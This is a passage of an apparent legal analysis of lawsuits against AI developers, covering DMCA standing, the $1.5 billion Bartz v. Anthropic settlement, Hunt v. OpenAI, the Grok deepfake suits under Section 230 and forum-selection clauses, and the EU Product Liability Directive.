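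The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called the *Raw Story* decision the first to dismiss this kind of DMCA claim for lack of standing. Federal judges in California had dismissed similar claims against AI companies based on their reading of the statute. The law firm Debevoise predicted in *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) that developers would probably keep defeating such claims early unless plaintiffs wrote better complaints.

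### The Intercept's similar claim

Two weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, reached a different result. The Intercept, also a news site, had sued OpenAI on the same day as Raw Story, through the same law firm. Rakoff let its claim over the removal of copyright information go forward against OpenAI but dismissed its claims against Microsoft.

Rakoff compared the harm to copyright infringement, which is an interference with property. Someone who makes an unauthorized copy violates the owner's rights even if nobody else sees it. On that view, The Intercept did not have to show that OpenAI had distributed its articles.

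Rakoff's comparison seems better, because the DMCA provision exists to protect copyright, and courts have long let owners sue over private copies. But McMahon's view has some force, because deleting a byline does not copy anything, and the sites had not sued OpenAI for copying. If the copying was the real injury, they arguably chose the wrong claim.

The Intercept's case later joined other copyright suits against OpenAI before a single judge in Manhattan. No public report shows a final ruling on its claim or an appeals court decision resolving the disagreement between McMahon and Rakoff. For now, a publisher's standing to bring this claim may depend on which judge hears it.

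### Why Bartz v. Anthropic got further

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. The full number emerged only during discovery, after Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in San Francisco in August 2024. They claimed copyright infringement, so standing was not a serious obstacle, even though Anthropic had not distributed the books.

The Bartz plaintiffs avoided most other barriers as well. They sued in Anthropic's home city, unlike the music publishers, who lost months by suing the company in Tennessee. Their claims concerned their books, not their use of Claude, so a class waiver in Claude's terms was not an obstacle. Section 230 does not protect companies from federal copyright claims.

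The authors therefore got a decision on the merits within a year. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (Fortune, 2026). He based the training ruling on fair use, an exception to copyright. The case over the pirated copies was heading for trial.

The authors could also claim statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss. Without them, a copyright owner normally has to prove how much they lost or how much the infringer earned from the copying. If Anthropic had bought a $15 novel instead of pirating it, the author might have earned $2. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Awarding them without proof of financial loss is consistent with *TransUnion*, because the unauthorized copying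 is itself a concrete injury and the statute only supplies the amount.

Statutory damages are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication, so the class covered only books registered in time. The books also had to be on an agreed list and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN.

Alsup certified the class in July 2025, so the authors could sue on behalf of every copyright owner of a qualifying book. A class action for damages requires, among other things, that the questions members share outweigh the questions specific to each. Anthropic had downloaded all the books from the same few sources, so a jury could consider its conduct once for the whole class. The families suing over ChatGPT would find this requirement much harder to meet, because each has to prove what one person read and why that person died.

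Suing as a class also made the case affordable. The authors' lawyers had spent about 22,500 hours on it by December 2025, more than any single author would pay for to recover $750, or even $150,000.

Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification, but in late August 2025, before the court had decided whether to grant the review, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Publishers Weekly (2025) contrasted the speed of the agreement with the years-long dispute over Google's book-scanning settlement.

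### What each book was worth

The final list contained 482,460 books, so the settlement came to about $3,109 per book. The table compares that with what a jury could have awarded.

| Damages per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

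The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that it was too low. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, disagreed in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026). She wrote that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a verdict of several billion dollars could have led to years of appeals. She also cited Alsup's observation that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases.

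Her reasoning is persuasive, but Anthropic probably agreed to pay four times the minimum because it faced the threat of a much larger verdict. Even if a jury had awarded only a tenth of the maximum for willful infringement, the company would have owed $7.2 billion.

Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. After fees and expenses, about $3,127 remains for each claimed book, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan reprinted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). A publisher that still holds rights to a book gets half of that amount by default.

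Three notices of appeal followed in August. Two came from law firms and challenged only the fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). The third came from a class member who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. There is no public report of how these appeals ended.

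They did not stop the first payments, which reached authors in the week of November 23 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). Owners received $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total. Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest. Its stock market listing on November 19 started a 30-day deadline, so it must pay by about December 19. The blog post *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) estimates that the second payment will be around $930 per book.

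### What the settlement did not cover

The settlement compensated class members for Anthropic's acquiring and keeping pirated copies of their books. They also gave up claims over Anthropic's past training on the listed books, but Alsup had already ruled that training was lawful, so those claims were worth little. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no commercially released model had been trained on the pirated collections. It has to destroy the pirated files but does not have to change or delete any model.

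Authors can still sue over text that Claude produces, and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Several objectors asked for additions such as a licensing system or credit for authors in Claude's answers. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement's scope.

Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, so a developer can avoid this kind of liability by buying the books. The $3,109 is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would owe for training on books it had bought, and an even poorer guide to damages for an injury caused by a chatbot, where no statute sets a minimum amount.

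Many authors whose books Anthropic pirated received nothing. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* reports that the pirate databases held about seven million works, but fewer than 500,000 qualified for the settlement. The larger number probably includes many duplicates, but some authors were excluded only because their publishers had not registered their books. These authors gave up no claims in the settlement, so they can sue separately. Without statutory damages, however, an author would have to prove a loss, which might be a few dollars, or show that Anthropic had profited from that particular book.

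Anthropic had copied unregistered books in the same way as registered ones, so the injury was the same, but whether a suit was worth bringing depended on registration. Registration probably also explains much of the difference between Bartz and Raw Story, because the news sites would have had a more conventional claim if they had registered their articles and sued over the copying.

### A request to block ChatGPT in Hawaii

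Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, wanted a court to act before anyone was hurt. He sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself, after spending two years trying to get the state legislature to regulate AI. In his Scientific American essay, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted the court to block ChatGPT in Hawaii only until OpenAI adopted safety measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

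Hunt claimed that ChatGPT was defectively and negligently designed, that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers, and that the chatbot was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. OpenAI responded that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also argued that AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the president.

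Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint that September in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), without deciding whether ChatGPT was dangerous. She found problems with both the injury and the remedy.

The harms Hunt described were too speculative. He had written that professional jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture. A plaintiff seeking an injunction has to show that a future injury is likely. Otake relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and others feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs' fears depended on a long chain of guesses. In other cases, the Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but Hunt's allegations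 were probably too vague to meet that standard either.

His complaint was also a generalized grievance, an objection to something that affects the plaintiff in the same way as everyone else. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety set him apart from other residents. Otake replied that expertise does not give someone a personal stake in a case. She quoted a 2024 decision in which a federal judge in California told plaintiffs worried about AI's risks to humanity that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

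Finally, Hunt had not shown that blocking ChatGPT would help, since other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though regulation would have reduced global warming only slightly. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had authorized such challenges to the agency's decisions, whereas Hunt had no comparable right to sue OpenAI.

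Otake let him revise most of his claims. In October 2025 he filed a new complaint and asked again for an order blocking AI in the state, and the court told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). There is no public report of a final ruling.

### Could anyone sue before a catastrophe?

Hunt's complaint was weak because it described harm to Hawaii in general, but a better one would still face a difficult standard. The rule against generalized grievances is not the main problem, because the Supreme Court has recognized that an injury can be concrete even if many people share it. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, for example, each victim would suffer personally.

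The harder task is to show that the catastrophe is likely enough and that a particular developer would cause it. Courts have sometimes accepted very small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the rule would give each person only about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. The group had almost half a million members, so it could expect about two to four of them to get the disease. Those figures came from established models of ozone loss and skin cancer. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend much more on personal judgment, and experts disagree widely about them. The 2006 decision also came before *Clapper*.

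A plaintiff has a better chance if a specific danger is already costing them money. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), conventional alfalfa farmers had standing to challenge the government's approval of a genetically engineered variety because bees could carry its pollen to their fields, and the farmers had to pay to test their crops. Similarly, a water company might have standing if it had to replace its control system because a developer was about to release a model that could break into it. The company would need good evidence of the danger, because *Clapper* also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

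A person whom a chatbot has already injured may still be unable to get an injunction in federal court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could sue for damages but could not seek a ban on chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Ana could likewise sue for damages over the gas she inhaled, but if she has stopped using the chatbot, she might not have standing to seek an order requiring the developer to fix it for others.

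### State courts and attorneys general

The federal rules on standing do not bind state courts. Hunt cited Hawaii decisions that he said gave standing to people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue, but Otake had to apply the stricter federal test. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's constitution does not require a plaintiff to show a factual injury if a law gives them the right to sue.

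If Hunt had sued in state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the case to federal court, but it would have had trouble arguing there that he lacked standing. A federal judge who finds that the plaintiff in a removed case lacks standing normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

Hunt would still have needed a valid claim under state law. Product liability and negligence normally require an injury that has already happened. Nuisance law is more flexible because courts can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste, although no disaster had occurred. One judge added that a lower probability should be enough if the possible harm is severe. That reasoning would help someone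 worried about an AI catastrophe, but the village had evidence about particular chemicals and the ground beneath the site. A court would probably want similarly specific evidence about an AI system.

State attorneys general are in a stronger position than private citizens because they can enforce state law in their own courts, and consumer protection statutes often let them seek an injunction against deceptive practices without proving that a particular person was hurt. If the nine states already suing OpenAI win, a court could order the company to stop misleading consumers about safety, but their claims would be a poor basis for stopping the release of a more powerful model.

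Hawaii's attorney general is suing oil companies in state court over climate change. The day before Hawaii sued, the federal government asked a federal court to block the suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the government's case for lack of standing in April 2026 (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026), the government's predictions about how an unfiled suit would turn out and might harm it were not a concrete injury. An AI developer that asked a federal court to block a state's suit in advance could face the same objection, although a threat to sue that developer specifically would be a more concrete injury.

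Attorneys general can also obtain safety measures without suing. OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it restructured in October 2025, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the company. Their conditions included a safety committee that can halt a model's release. They did not have to show that ChatGPT had injured anyone or was about to. However, they would not have the same leverage over a developer that no charity had ever controlled.

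## The Grok image suits: Section 230 and choice of court

Hunt's suit in Hawaii failed partly because the harm he feared had not happened yet, but Ashley St. Clair sued over harm she says had already occurred. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered images publicly. St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, alleges that Grok made sexualized images of her, including some that showed her as a child. She sued Grok's developer, Musk's company xAI, in New York on January 15, 2026.

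Section 230 normally protects a social network from liability for pictures its users post. Here the network's own chatbot made the pictures, so St. Clair's suit could show whether the protection extends to AI-generated content. But xAI first argued that she had to sue in Texas.

### The suits and the companies behind Grok

St. Clair's claims include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Eight days after she sued, xAI faced a proposed class action in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026).

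The class action is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José and has four pseudonymous plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes their allegations. Three posted photographs of themselves on X in the first days of January and found altered versions within two days. The fourth, South Carolina Roe, does not appear to be an X user. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize images of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim is only about making them, while St. Clair's is also about publishing.

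The defendant has changed since January. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. A newer suit over Grok subscriptions names SpaceXAI LLC and X.AI Corp., according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). X Corp., which runs the social network, is a separate company in the same group. SpaceX's money makes Grok's developer less likely to go bankrupt as Character Technologies did, but a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts.

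xAI's reported defenses in St. Clair's suit and the class action have mostly been procedural. It asked to move both cases to Texas. In San José, it also wanted the plaintiffs to use their real names and asked Judge Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. He let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms in July, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, and in September he refused to pause the case or transfer it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. None of these reported rulings decided whether Section 230 protects xAI.

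### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 a year after a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. After the ruling, services that tried to remove harmful posts seemed to face more legal risk than services that ignored what their users wrote. Under the statute's main provision, an online service cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider".

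Federal courts in California use a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), and courts elsewhere use similar ones. Section 230 blocks a claim under state law if:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some content.
3. Someone else provided that content.

xAI should have little trouble with the first part, because the statute defines these services broadly. The third part is the main difficulty for any AI developer. An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" mean that two people can be providers of the same content. A company can also be protected for some of the content on its website and not for the rest.

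The leading case on shared responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each user saw. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 did not protect these features, because the company had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. But the court held that Section 230 did protect the site's open comment box, where users could write whatever they liked.

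Material contribution means helping to make the content unlawful, not merely helping someone publish it. Losing Section 230 protection does not make a company liable. Roommates.com lost that protection but won its case in 2012, when the same court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

The statute also has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property. Appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers state laws against using someone's likeness without permission. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that it does not, and the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in 2021 that it does. Whether a likeness claim by someone shown in a deepfake survives could therefore depend on which circuit's rule applies.

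### Four kinds of AI output

How the test applies to AI depends on what the system produced. Suppose Ana's chatbot answered her question about mold by quoting a cleaning blog that recommended mixing two dangerous products. The developer would have a strong defense because the blogger wrote the harmful advice. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when an automatic excerpt in its search results placed a man's name beside words about a sex crime from a different case. Google had shortened the text but had not written it.

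A summary is harder to classify. If the blog recommended the mixture and the chatbot paraphrased the recommendation, the developer could argue that the danger still came from the blogger. If the blog warned readers never to mix the products and the summary left out "never", the chatbot introduced the danger. Similarly, the court in *Roommates.com* said that a website would lose its protection if it removed the word "not" from a user's statement that someone did not steal a piece of art.

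The Section 230 defense is weakest when the chatbot invents something, as ChatGPT did about Walters. Without an earlier author, it is hard to identify the other "information content provider." The developer could point to the user's question, but a question about a person does not accuse them of embezzlement.

Grok's altered images have more than one source. A person took the original photo, a user asked for a change, and Grok produced a new picture, which users sometimes reposted. X Corp. could argue that it only hosted what users posted, or even that the images came from xAI, which is legally a separate company. A court might be reluctant to let one business protect itself by splitting the chatbot and the social network between two subsidiaries, but Section 230 has no special rule for companies in the same group.

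### Is the user or the developer the author?

xAI's best argument is that the user decides what Grok makes. Someone who types "remove her clothes" has chosen the element that makes the image unlawful. The *Roommates.com* court said that a search engine does not contribute to discrimination merely because someone uses it to look for a white roommate. xAI could describe Grok as a neutral tool of the same kind, which edits holiday photos as readily as it undresses people.

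A developer can add that its model learned from text and pictures that other people made. The statute's definition of an online service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and organize or translate it. A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. A developer that could be liable for every answer might also block much useful and lawful material, which is the kind of overreaction Congress hoped to prevent.

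xAI has also gone to court against a user. In July 2026 it sued one over child sexual abuse images made with Grok, while facing suits over such images itself, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). That fits its interest in placing responsibility on users. But proving that the user was responsible would not clear xAI, because the statute allows for more than one provider.

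St. Clair's complaint calls what Grok generates "xAI's own creation". The user provides only a clothed photo and a few words, and Grok has to generate the naked body, including the skin, the pose and the lighting. With ordinary photo-editing software, the user would have to do most of that work. The argument that Grok's output comes from other people because it was trained on their work goes too far, since a novelist who learned to write from other people's books is still the author of a novel.

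The two legislators who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. These remarks do not bind courts, but they match the most natural reading of "in part". St. Clair has the better argument about an image that Grok altered. xAI's argument would be stronger if a user typed a false accusation and asked Grok only to correct the spelling.

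### Rulings on generative AI so far

In *Bouck*, a social media advertising case, a federal judge let claims survive a motion to dismiss on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, which would remove its Section 230 protection. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse the decision. The theory arguably fits Grok even better, because advertisers normally review and pay for an ad, whereas Grok posted its images directly.

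Other well-known AI cases offer limited guidance on Section 230, because the rulings in Garcia's, Walters's and Starbuck's suits did not depend on it.

Developers may have tactical reasons for not raising Section 230. To use it, a developer has to argue that the output is someone else's content, which fits poorly with a claim that the output is the developer's own protected speech. It could also be awkward in copyright suits, where developers argue that their models produce new material instead of repeating their training data. A company facing several suits has to consider how a judge in one case will read its arguments in another.

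### Social media cases and defective design

Several courts have rejected Section 230 defenses by social media companies, but those decisions are not rulings about chatbots. In the social media cases, everyone agrees that users or other third parties supplied the videos and messages, so the plaintiffs rely on the second part of the test. They argue that they are suing the company for designing a dangerous product, not for publishing.

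This approach draws heavily on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a high-speed car crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing or deleting any user's message.

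Young people who say they became addicted to social media make a similar argument about features that keep them on an app. In November 2025 a California state judge rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases to juries, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). In 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. In June Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

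Meta has a point, since few people would scroll for hours without videos they wanted to watch. The plaintiff answers that the same videos would have done less harm on an app that did not keep serving them. If appeals courts side with Meta, design claims will become much harder to bring against any service that displays other people's posts. A chatbot user could still argue that no one but the developer provided the content, so cases against AI developers do not depend on the verdict, though it is useful to them.

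St. Clair can use both arguments. Her design claim is that xAI released an image tool without adequate safeguards. xAI restricted the image feature on January 8, 2026, about a month after opening it to all X users, which is some evidence that it could have prevented the harm without checking every post. The families suing over ChatGPT also blame its design.

Relying on a design argument alone is risky, as St. Clair's law firm, C.A. Goldberg, learned when it represented Matthew Herrick. Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent hundreds of men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to block the fake profiles. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Section 230 barred those claims because they were really about another user's content. In St. Clair's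 case, by contrast, the company's software made the harmful content.

A claim that gets past Section 230 may still not fit ordinary tort law. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The claims concerned children's mental health, but were brought by the districts rather than by the children who said they had become ill.

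### How a forum-selection clause moves a suit

The Supreme Court has made forum-selection clauses hard to escape. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a woman from Washington State slipped on a ship off Mexico. Her ticket required passengers to sue in Florida, and the Court enforced the clause even though she had no chance to negotiate it. The Court reasoned that a company with customers from many places has a legitimate interest in limiting where they can sue, and that passengers may benefit through lower fares.

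*Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013) made the rule stricter for federal cases. A judge deciding whether to transfer a suit normally considers the plaintiff's choice of court and the convenience of both sides. If the parties agreed to a valid clause naming a court, the judge gives no weight to the plaintiff's choice and assumes that court is convenient for both sides. Only unusual public interests can justify keeping the case. The plaintiff can still argue that they never agreed to the clause or that it is invalid.

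Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas. xAI's terms also require users to bring covered disputes in specific Texas courts, wherever they live, according to ConductAtlas. X's headquarters in Bastrop is outside the federal district named in X's terms. Eric Goldman told KQED that companies usually choose courts near their facilities and called X's choice "a form of judge shopping". Judge Reed O'Connor, one of the few federal judges in Fort Worth, has presided over two Musk-related suits and listed Tesla stock in his 2023 financial disclosure.

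Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* argues that courts should refuse to enforce a clause written to obtain favorable judges, because such clauses damage public faith in the courts. Even if that argument is correct, it would be hard to win with, because a plaintiff would have to prove the motive, and the post predicts that X would offer an innocent explanation, such as the location of its lawyers.

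### St. Clair's dispute over Texas

St. Clair sued in a New York state court, asking for damages and an immediate order to stop xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her. xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan the same day, Newsday reported. The move made it possible for a judge to transfer the case to a federal court in Texas. A New York state judge cannot transfer a case to another state and could only have dismissed or paused it.

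Within days, Judge Andrew Carter denied St. Clair's request for immediate relief, told xAI to explain why he should not grant an injunction, and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (Mealey's, 2026). He later ordered the transfer. St. Clair asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a rare order that directs a lower judge to correct a serious error. She also asked Carter to delay the transfer, because an appeals court in New York usually loses its power over a case once the file reaches Texas. In July he refused, finding that she had not shown her petition was likely to succeed, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026).

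On the day St. Clair sued, xAI sued her in Texas. It alleged that she had broken her user agreement by filing in New York, and it asked for money. In April she asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the Texas suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August xAI asked him to let the suit proceed, Law360 reported in *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

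xAI did not need that second suit to enforce the clause, because a motion in New York could achieve the same result. Its separate claim for money is more worrying for other plaintiffs. Someone who files in the wrong court usually risks only delay and the cost of a transfer. If a company can also recover damages for the breach, perhaps including its legal fees, a person with little money may decide not to test whether the clause is valid. On the other hand, a clause is a promise, and a company that has to defend itself in a court the user agreed to avoid does suffer some expense.

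### Did users agree to the clause?

Disputes over which court should hear a case often depend on the design of the screen that presents the terms of service, and X has won many of them. In October 2025 a federal judge in California transferred an antitrust suit against X by the AI company Eliza Labs to Texas because Eliza Labs had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025) reports that a judge in Connecticut also transferred a father's complaint that the network had not removed a post about his daughter.

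Some of these victories came against weak opposition. The father had no lawyer. In another case, Anthony Trupia did not respond to X's motion, according to the order published by Counsel Stack (2026). *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) discusses a third plaintiff, Chen, who sued without a lawyer over a closed account. Chen had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about new terms. The judge held him to the Texas clause, but Goldman doubts that a competent lawyer would have lost on this issue, because X did not tell users in the notice that clicking the button meant they agreed.

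Grok user Austin Skaggs's privacy suit stayed in California in August 2026 because of the layout of Grok's page. Judge Beth Labson Freeman noted that the box for typing questions was in the top third of a mostly empty page, and that the notice about terms was at the bottom, where a user had little reason to look. The link in the notice was white and not underlined, and the text around it was light gray, according to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog.

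Another California judge reached a similar conclusion in October about Devin Rose, who sued over the automatic renewal of his $30 monthly Grok subscription. xAI wanted arbitration, but Rose had signed up by clicking a button well above the notice. Companies could avoid most of these disputes by making users tick a box, as J.F. had to do on Character.AI. A few users might give up at that step, but the company would have much better evidence that the others agreed.

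The San José class action involved X's screens as well as Grok's. xAI said the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had no screenshot of either sign-up screen. One of the three had joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind users to later changes. South Carolina Roe had a simpler objection, because she had apparently never accepted X's terms.

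### What changes when the court changes

A forum-selection clause is less drastic than an arbitration clause, because St. Clair still gets a judge, a public record, a possible jury trial and a right to appeal. But she lives in New York City, and it took almost six months just to reach the ruling denying a delay in the transfer of her case. An influencer with a well-known law firm can litigate in another state more easily than most people whose photos Grok altered.

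The transfer can also change which state's law applies. After an ordinary transfer, the new court decides that question using the old court's rules. *Atlantic Marine* made an exception for cases where the plaintiff sued in violation of a valid forum-selection clause, so a Texas judge would start with Texas's rules.

A federal judge in Texas follows the Fifth Circuit, which has read Section 230's protection broadly. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the court held that Section 230 barred a claim that MySpace should have done more to keep a 13-year-old girl off its site, where she met a man who later assaulted her. In 2023 the circuit's judges voted eight to seven against reconsidering their approach in a case about Snapchat. St. Clair's defective-design argument is therefore probably weaker in Texas than it would be in California, where *Lemmon* applies.

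The MySpace and Snapchat cases should be less of an obstacle to her argument that xAI made the images, because they concerned messages between people. If the Texas court and Judge Pitts both rule on Section 230, they could reach different conclusions about the same feature of the same chatbot, and the appeals would go to different courts.

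## New laws that lower or raise the barriers

Legislators can remove many of these barriers, or add new ones, without waiting for courts to agree. The European Union has gone furthest, with a new Product Liability Directive that replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. In the United States, a few states have passed narrower laws on chatbots. Some bills in Congress would help injured users, and others would override state law.

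### What the EU directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the EU's 27 member states to pass national laws under which a manufacturer must pay compensation if its defective product kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

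The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product in Article 4, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. The directive's recitals, which are explanatory notes before the articles, extend this rule to software that people use over the internet and treat AI providers as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail under the directive.

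But the recitals also say that "information" is not a product, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against the Austrian newspaper Krone, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user could reply that software generated the answer, and that under the recitals a manufacturer stays liable for a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behavior. The user seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

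Article 8 gives injured people more companies to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules work better for physical goods than for chatbots, since an American developer that offers its app directly online may have no importer.

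Article 8 also makes a company that supplies a defective component, such as the model inside another company's app, liable alongside the app's maker. Article 4 defines "manufacturer" to include a company that presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on a product, so a parent company could be liable for a chatbot that carries its brand even if a subsidiary built it.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. This is a big change in countries where claimants normally see few of the other side's documents. Belgium's government has acknowledged that Article 9 goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey of national laws by the law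 firm Reed Smith. Article 9 is still narrower than American discovery, because it gives claimants no right to question engineers under oath before trial.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose.
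- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the recitals, which give AI as an example, claimants are not expected to explain how the system works. The company can rebut each presumption. In a case like the Raines', OpenAI could still point to other possible causes of the suicide.

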